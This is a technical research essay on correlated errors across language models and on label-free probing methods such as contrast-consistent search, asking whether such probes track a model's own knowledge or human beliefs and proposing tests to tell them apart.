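Zhou and colleagues also moved internal states between models with a rotation, as in the Stanford experiment. They inserted a state from the English model into the German one as it completed a sentence about a country's capital. In most cases, the prediction shifted to the English model's answer. One of their measures counts any rise in the probability of that answer as a success, which is easier to achieve than a changed answer. Like the Stanford swap, this experiment doesn't test for a shared truth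 feature.

An earlier study, *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025), compared English, French and Chinese versions of BERT, an older kind of language model. The researchers fitted a rotation between the models on half of the sentences in *The Little Prince* and tested it on the other half. The correlation between models was on average 0.115 higher than for untrained models, and 0.154 higher in the best layers. The models may have converged on what the sentences mean, but because the novel is fiction, it contains few facts about the real world for them to converge on.

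Training two models on different languages also doesn't guarantee that their data contains different beliefs. German and Chinese encyclopaedias describe many of the same events, newspapers translate each other's stories, and popular myths spread between languages. The models could learn from entirely different sentences and still pick up the same misconception. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* concludes that convergence among English-centred models looks more like a product of shared training-data statistics than an abstraction independent of architecture, but leaves the question open.

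A better test would use a belief that is common in one language and rare in another. For decades, Korean media reported that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running could kill. Researchers could use uncontroversial facts to find a truth direction in a model trained only on Korean text and in another trained only on Portuguese, then check how each direction classifies the fan claim. If the directions tracked local belief, the Korean one would be more likely to classify the claim as true. If both classified it as false, the result would favour the truth explanation, provided that the Korean text didn't contain many debunkings.

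Splitting text by date would allow the same comparison for beliefs that have changed, as long as the older text contains some evidence against the old error.

### When models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the team looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

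More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. On the second leaderboard, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74%. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the first leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy raises the prediction from 40% to 45%, while having the same developer adds 7 points and having the same architecture adds 8.

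The shared-data explanation predicts this result, because better models should fit the same human text more closely, including its mistakes. But more accurate models get different questions wrong than less accurate ones do, so a faulty answer key can create the same trend.

Suppose a test marks the wrong answer as correct on 20 questions, and every model answers those questions correctly. Two weak models are also both wrong on 200 correctly marked questions, and they choose the same wrong option on a third of these. They therefore agree on about 87 of 220 apparent errors, or 39%. Two strong models are both wrong on only 20 correctly marked questions, and they also choose the same wrong option on a third. They agree on about 27 of 40 apparent errors, or 67%. The strong models' agreement rate is much higher even though they share no more misconceptions than the weak ones.

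### Misconceptions and bad questions

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It is unclear from the description whether this figure is how often pairs of models matched or the share of incorrect models that chose the most popular wrong option. The second measure can be much higher than the first. For example, if two models guess at random among three wrong options, the most popular option has an average share of 67%, but the models match only 33% of the time.

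A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, which is better than the average model (about 0.75) but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.905). If 15 models with that average accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would score about 0.98. The actual vote scored lower because the models made errors on the same questions.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This doesn't support their conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

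Of the ten questions that most models missed, Manrique and colleagues trace two to a document that the models didn't receive and one to a court ruling issued after their training. Another was ambiguous, one concerned contested doctrine, and one contained an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". In two more, the right option was "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid. None of the likely causes is clearly a popular misconception. These ten are extreme cases, though, and can't explain the agreement on the many questions that only some models missed.

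Shared errors about writing systems look more like a common distortion in the training text. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether people write it from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions. Each model got between 18.5% and 25.5% of the questions wrong, so if their errors were independent, all four would have been wrong together on only five or six questions. The models mostly erred by giving a script a feature it lacks.

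The answer key is again open to dispute. One question, whether a script was used for religion, accounts for 44% of the shared errors, and Fukui accepts that informed experts could disagree about it. Without that question, 97 shared errors remain, still far more than expected by chance. But some scripts are more obscure than others, which alone would make errors overlap. Fukui attributes the pattern to the unequal written record that empires left behind. The overlap fits that explanation but doesn't distinguish it from other reasons the models' training text might be distorted.

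An assessor who finds a shared wrong answer should therefore check for several causes before calling it a human misconception:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| People commonly believe the wrong answer | Ask people the same question, and count how often each answer appears in training text |
| The question is hard and invites a shortcut | Let the models reason for longer and see whether the error disappears |
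| The models lack information | Supply the missing document or ruling |
| The key is wrong or disputed | Have several experts answer without seeing the key |

TruthfulQA was an early attempt to isolate the first cause. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released its 817 questions in 2021. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models were better at imitating the falsehoods in their training text.

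The models in the early result had mostly learned only to predict text. Developers have since added training on human ratings and examples, and the chatbots that researchers tested in 2025 rejected popular myths about psychology more often than people did. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned some of them directly. It is therefore hard to know how much of the improvement comes from size. The early result is still a clear case of models repeating more human errors as they got better at predicting human text, but it is no longer a guide to how larger chatbots behave.

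### How many independent witnesses?

Shared errors reduce how much we learn from asking several models. Suppose that n models each estimate a quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

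m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation of errors | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates. It doesn't apply directly to majority votes, and the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found is not a correlation of 0.6. But votes can lose independent information in a similar way. Kohli estimated in 2026 that a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

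The correlation also has to measure the right kind of error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro describes the models as a single oracle with noise and puts their effective number at 1.3. The formula gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is its limit as the number of models grows.

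Both figures overstate how much the models depend on one another. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's forecasts are compared with the same outcomes, so part of the error is the same for all of them, even if they reason independently.

Two forecasters' total errors, the differences between their forecasts and the outcomes, can be highly correlated even when their mistakes about the probability are unrelated. Suppose both predict fair coin tosses, and each knows that the probability is 0.5 but reports it with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's own error has a variance of 0.01, so the correlation between their total errors is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

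Real questions are more predictable than coin tosses, so the distortion is probably smaller, but Spiro doesn't correct for it. Comparing the models with human forecasters on the same questions would help, because both would face the same outcomes. Spiro instead cites earlier research that found typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but that research may have involved more predictable quantities.

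The same problem affects Spiro's comparison between models and people. Before the release of ChatGPT, models and human forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of an event on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence that models inherited human biases, because there were only five topics and the result fell just short of statistical significance. If technology questions happened to resolve "no" unusually often, models and people would both appear to overestimate the chance of technology events, even if neither had learned from the other.

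### Shared errors inside the models

Statements that are already true or false avoid the problem of chance outcomes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used such statements to test 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They examined both the models' answers and linear probes on their activations. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation of these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

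p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)]·√[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For example, if both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, they both accept 4% + 4.8% = 8.8% of them. In this case, greater accuracy helps much more than greater independence, since halving each error rate while ρ stays at 0.3 lowers the total to 3.7%, whereas only reducing ρ to 0.2 lowers it to 7.2%.

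In the experiments too, reading activations produced better judgements without making the models more independent of each other. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' answers to match the rate at which the simplest probes accepted claims. Pairs of models then both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their answers, compared with 9.1% according to the probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the second fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers.

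Neither faulty labels nor shared training examples fully explain the correlation. Faulty labels would make accurate probes appear to err together, but the probes' errors still had a correlation of 0.36 on curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes. The two probes in each pair also learned from the same labelled examples, but training them on different examples left the correlation about the same for the simplest probes and lowered it by only 0.04 for a more elaborate type.

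Choosing models from different families also helped little. With the simplest probes, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the more elaborate probes, that share was slightly higher for models from different families than for models from the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues then tested how many of the shared errors they could catch without labels by looking for contradictions. They gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. In one pair, one claim is that 61 is less than 72 and the other is that 61 is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the check misses the error.

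On three datasets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in answers. For the probes, it caught 5% to 39% of shared errors. Many of the errors it missed were consistent in both models. Contrast-consistent search rewards this kind of consistency, so it could select a direction that misclassifies the same claims in both models without producing a contradiction.

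## Telling a model's own knowledge from its picture of human belief

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for truth without labels, using one rule of logic, that a statement and its denial can't both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) turned this rule into a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible.

They record the model's activations for each question with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and with the answer "No" (x⁻). They then subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, because the probe might otherwise just recognise the last word. The probe turns each result into a score p between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. The loss for one question is

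L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless at least one score is close to 0.

Consider two claims, "Paris is in France" and "People learn better in their preferred learning style". The second is false but widely believed. Four imaginary probes might score the claims like this:

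| Probe | Paris (Yes, No) | Learning styles (Yes, No) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Tracks human belief | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Undecided about everything | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accepts everything | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.71 |

The loss rules out the undecided probe and the one that accepts everything, but it is the same for a probe that tracks truth, one that tracks human belief, and one that tracks truth with every score reversed. Burns and colleagues therefore tried each probe with its scores as given and with them reversed, and kept the version that was more accurate on the test data. This choice uses the correct answers and means that no probe can score below 50%.

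Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference for one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Beginning the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The misleading prompt hardly affected most of the other models, so this is mainly evidence about one model. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive and identifying what a text was about. People know the answers to such questions, so the results can't show whether CCS found truth or human belief.

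### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the problem goes far beyond human belief, because a probe can have zero loss while following any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. The probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss because its two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. They also proved that, for any probe and any chosen set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. This is because swapping the "Yes" and "No" scores for a question reverses the answer but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged.

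These theorems show that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can compute them or that training will find them. The search's result depends on how salient each feature is, so the team ran experiments to see which feature it returns.

In the simplest one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran the search on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

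*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how the added word can mislead the search even though both versions of a prompt contain it. A plain detector for "Banana" would give the two versions equal scores and have a high loss. But let s be +1 if the prompt gives the answer "positive" and −1 if it gives "negative", and let d be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If the model represents the product s·d along a direction of its own, the two versions of each prompt have opposite values on it, as the loss requires. The product also averages zero over all the "positive" versions, so subtracting the average doesn't remove it. The correctness of an answer is likewise a product, of s and the review's real sentiment.

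An opinion in the prompt can mislead the search in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen opinion such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly on the reviews. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

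A subtler experiment did not include a stated opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the right answer.

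Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the stated-opinion experiment may track only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion. That explanation doesn't fit the unstated-opinion experiment, but Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce that experiment's result in three other models. They also found that stated opinions misled the search less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The evidence is therefore strong that label-free search can find the wrong feature, but weaker that this feature is a simulated belief.

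### Burns's case for a short list of candidates

Burns recognised the risk of finding human belief rather than the model's own knowledge, and guessed in 2022 that language models at the time represented little more than what people would call true. The argument for optimism is about future models that know more than people do.

It starts from the claim that such a model will represent whether a statement is actually true. Suppose a prompt lists hard questions with correct answers that no human knows. A good enough predictor should continue with more correct answers, which requires it to represent that the writer is accurate. Burns gave this claim a probability of roughly 75% to 80%, mostly because developers might be able to make it true by changing the prompt or the training.

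Burns then argues that the model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Knowing whether a claim is true, or whether people would accept it, helps predict many texts, but knowing whether Bill Gates would accept it helps with only a few. Researchers could list the features by running the search repeatedly, each time looking for a direction uncorrelated with those already found. Choosing one of k features takes log₂ k bits of information, which is one bit for two features and only ten for 1,024.

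One of those bits could come from questions that people can't answer. The human-belief feature should give scores near 0.5 on them, while the feature for the model's own knowledge should give scores near 0 or 1. CCS would help, since a probe that scores everything near 0.5 has a high loss.

But people are often confidently wrong rather than undecided. A feature that tracked the textbooks of the 1940s would give a high score to the false claim that people have 48 chromosomes. Confidence is also a poor sign of knowledge. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no right answer. If a method were equally confident about both, the maths problems would account for 50% of the variation in its scores. The figure was below 60% for every method that worked without labels or with labels only for easier tasks. This shows that a probe can be confident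 about claims that have no right answer, though it doesn't directly test questions that leave people undecided, because people do hold firm political opinions.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, replied that the features' simplicity matters more than their number. A model trained to predict text must already work out what the writer will say next. The question is whether the truth is simpler to read from the model's activations than the answer that minimises its loss.

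For example, the lowest-loss continuation of a brain-training advertisement treats "We only use 10% of our brain" as true. If the model represents what the continuation treats as true along one direction, but can work out the actual truth only by combining scattered facts about brain scans and injuries, a search for simple features will find the former. If the truth also has a simple direction, predicting the advertisement requires both the truth and a model of the writer's mistakes, so the truth is easier to find. Christiano thought this second, better case more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level. But training with labels should then work too, so the label-free search would mainly be useful as a check.

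This seems to be the right way to frame the disagreement, because it turns an argument about how many features there are into something researchers can measure.

### Could there be hundreds of truth-like features?

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model would have only a few truth-like features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and language models can represent a great many features. A model that can play hundreds of roles might have a truth-like feature for each.

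The list could be much longer if a model represents each of d facts along its own direction, with the true version at +1 and the false version at −1. Any direction that combines the d facts with weights of +1 or −1 then gives every statement and its denial opposite scores. There are 2ᵈ such directions, and only one of them scores every fact correctly. With 100 facts there are about 10³⁰ directions, so ten bits would be far too few to identify the right one.

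This extreme case requires facts to have nothing in common inside the model. Some probes work on subjects they were not trained on, which suggests that recent models do have a partly general feature. That would rule out most of these combinations, but not a general feature that tracks human belief.

Some direct evidence suggests that models represent other people's beliefs separately from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, a colleague swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They trained probes on individual attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words. Many heads encoded what was really in the jug. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Adding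 a vector for "Noor believes this, but it is false" raised the model's accuracy on stories with a mistaken character from 33% to 66%, which suggests that the model can use this information.

Reality was more widely represented than belief in these stories, which lends some support to the view that truth is more salient. But the colleague swaps the milk in both versions of the example, so a probe could find the real contents by picking whichever milk the colleague put in. The stories also state the facts outright, unlike most texts that contain a misconception.

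Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar separation with historical beliefs. The direction that separates falsehoods people in an earlier era accepted from falsehoods they would have rejected was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that the two features are distinct, but the evidence covers past beliefs, not present ones.

### Attempts to repair the search

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractions before the search. They average the activations for the "Yes" and "No" versions of each prompt and group prompts with similar averages. Within each group, they then subtract the "Yes" average from the "Yes" versions and the "No" average from the "No" versions. If all the "Banana" prompts form one group, d is always +1 within it, so s·d equals s, and the subtraction removes both.

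In Mistral-7B, this method raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 when the prompts contained random words, and from 0.56 to 0.77 when they contained Alice's opinion. It works because the distraction is the same in both versions of a prompt. The human-belief feature is harder to remove because, like truth, it differs between the two versions, and the method has no obvious way to remove one and keep the other.

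Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their new method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. In another of their tests, with claims that included common misconceptions, describing a careful "Professor Smith" in the prompt raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.66 to 0.76. The new method made almost no difference to either figure. If CCS had found a fixed feature for the model's own knowledge, describing the professor should not have changed its accuracy.

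The method of Wen and colleagues looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA it reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on the correct labels. A method that picked out popular beliefs would do badly on these questions, but this one could still be picking out what fact-checkers have written, because a well-informed sceptic's labels are also easy to predict from one another. Wen and colleagues also couldn't check whether the model had seen the questions during training.

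Canavan and colleagues gave the most sceptical assessment in February 2026. Besides the maths problems, they used political claims from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the predictions of every method matched political leaning more closely than accuracy, except for a group of methods that combine many probes. The model was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, and may not have known whether many of the claims were true, which would make truth less salient.

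They also tried adding labelled examples from an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. This and the combined probes helped in some cases, but no method was reliable across all their tests. Instead of the full method of Wen and colleagues, they used a related one that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. None of their datasets measured what people believe about each claim, so the most important comparison for this question is still missing.

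Current label-free search can match training on correct labels when truth is the most salient feature, but it often fails when another feature is more salient. A researcher without labels can't easily tell which case applies.

### Choosing the feature that other models share

One simple way to choose among the candidates would be to use convergence and keep the feature that other models share. This would rule out quirks of a single model, such as a direction that reflects an odd association in its training text.

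But the rule doesn't remove quirks of the test data. Farquhar and colleagues got similar results with the distracting words "Banana" and "Shed" in other models, because every model read the same prompts. The models share a distraction of this kind, so it would pass the rule. Political leaning would also pass if models learn it from the same newspapers and forums.

The rule also keeps any belief that is common in the training text, for the same reason that ten copies of one chronicle agree on the season of a battle. It may even favour human belief over truth. Suppose people are wrong about 50 of 1,000 statements. One model has the right answer on 30 of these and another on 20, and each repeats the human mistake on the rest. If the two sets of right answers are independent, they will have about 12 statements in common. The features for the two models' own knowledge then disagree on about 18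 + 8 = 26 statements and agree on about 97.4% of the 1,000, while their human-belief features agree on all 1,000. A rule that picks the most widely shared feature would therefore pick human belief.

In the same example, applying the rule would mean losing anything that only the stronger model has learned, because its feature will differ from the others on exactly that point. Those are the cases in which people would most want to consult it. Sharing is better used to discard candidates that appear in only one model, with some other test to decide among the rest. Sharing would be more informative between models whose training texts contain different mistakes.

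### A test that separates knowledge from belief

People judge 950 of the same 1,000 statements correctly. A probe that tracks human belief perfectly is right 95% of the time. A probe that tracks truth but misreads 6% of statements at random is right 94% of the time, so the belief probe scores higher even though it tracks the wrong feature. Only the 50 statements that people get wrong can distinguish belief from truth, so researchers should report accuracy on those statements separately.

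Even those 50 statements are useful only where the model knows better. If it knows better on 20, a perfect probe for its own knowledge would get those 20 right and might get the other 30 wrong, scoring 97% overall. A perfect probe for human belief would score only 2 percentage points lower overall, but it would get all 20 wrong.

Finding these statements requires measuring what people believe and what the model knows separately. To measure human belief, researchers should survey people using the same wording as the test. A statement's reputation as a common myth isn't enough to show that people believe it, as the 10% claim showed.

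Measuring the model's knowledge is harder. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks the model each question five times in its ordinary role as an assistant and drops the questions where its answer disagrees with the facts. The model probably knows the answers to the questions that remain, but a probe could then succeed just by tracking what the model is about to say.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found a way round this problem. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it gives a different birthplace when asked directly where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the model itself contradicted when questioned directly. The same approach could work for misconceptions. A model that endorses learning styles in a lesson plan might still answer correctly when asked what controlled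 experiments found.

Combining the measurements gives four main kinds of statement:

| People | Model's usual answer | Model's answers to follow-up questions | What it means if the probe is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Nothing, because all the candidates agree |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The probe doesn't follow popular belief, but may follow the model's answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The probe follows neither popular belief nor the model's usual answer |
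| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Probably luck, or a mistake in the answer key |

Statements in the third row are the most valuable, but today's probes may well fail on them. Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers to trivia questions, then applied them to the models' own mistakes. The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer. The models retracted at most about a quarter of their wrong answers. Pushing the activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and pushing the other way nearly eliminated retractions.

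These probes therefore seem to detect what a model is treating as correct while it answers, rather than everything it could work out if asked. A failure in the third row could mean that the probe tracks human belief, or that it tracks what the model is temporarily treating as correct. Testing the same statements in the misleading context and on their own would help distinguish these explanations.

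### How many statements are enough?

The number of informative statements needed depends on how accurately the probe measures its feature. Suppose a truth probe would get 70% of these statements right and a human-belief probe 30%. Checking whether a probe gets more than half right then identifies its feature with about 95% reliability after 15 statements. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the same reliability requires about 65 statements. At 20 informative statements per 1,000, researchers would have to screen about 3,250 to find 65.

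They will need more if the statements are related. If the 65 statements come in groups of five on the same topic, and the probe's errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 65 provide only as much information as about 22 independent statements (65/(1 + 4 × 0.5)).

Mistakes in the answer key do far more damage here than in an ordinary test. If the key is wrong on 1% of the 1,000 statements, about 59 will look like human errors, and nine or ten of those will be errors in the key. So several experts should check every statement that people seem to get wrong.

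Researchers should also choose the layer and train the probe before looking at the informative statements. Training it on human labels for all 1,000 statements favours human belief from the start, because human belief fits every label while truth fits only 950. Training on statements that people reliably get right is safer. Researchers can also use those statements to determine which end of the direction means "true", much as Farquhar and colleagues did using only the texts on which Alice answered correctly.

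### Facts that nobody has written down

A probe could pass this test on known misconceptions and still fail on facts that no human knows. A misconception can appear in a dataset only after somebody has discovered that it is false, and usually somebody has published the correction. If the corrections are in the model's training data, a feature that tracks what researchers have written would pass the test but still reproduce the researchers' mistakes.

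Researchers could avoid this problem by using statements that experts got wrong until after the model's training text ended. But the model also has to know better than the experts did, perhaps because it has combined evidence from papers that nobody had read together. There may be very few such statements for any current model, and researchers would have to confirm each one with follow-up questions.

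Tasks where the answer comes from a record rather than from expert opinion are easier to find. When Wen and colleagues had a model guess the gender of bloggers, the answers came from the bloggers' own profiles. Their label-free method clearly beat the human annotators, so it wasn't simply copying human judgement. This is good evidence that a search without labels can go beyond what people can tell. It is an easy test, though, because people have no widely shared belief about who wrote a particular blog post, so a human-belief feature would have little to track. The posts were also public, so the model may have seen them in training, and new ones would be safer.

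To test whether a probe tracks the evidence or human belief, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text, including raw evidence against a set of misconceptions, but remove every written correction from one copy's text. They could then ask the copy trained without corrections follow-up questions to check that it can still work out the right answers from the evidence. Suppose it can. If its probe marks the misconceptions as true while the other copy's probe marks them as false, the probes were tracking the corrections. If both probes mark them as false, the feature they detect follows the evidence even when all the human commentary is mistaken.
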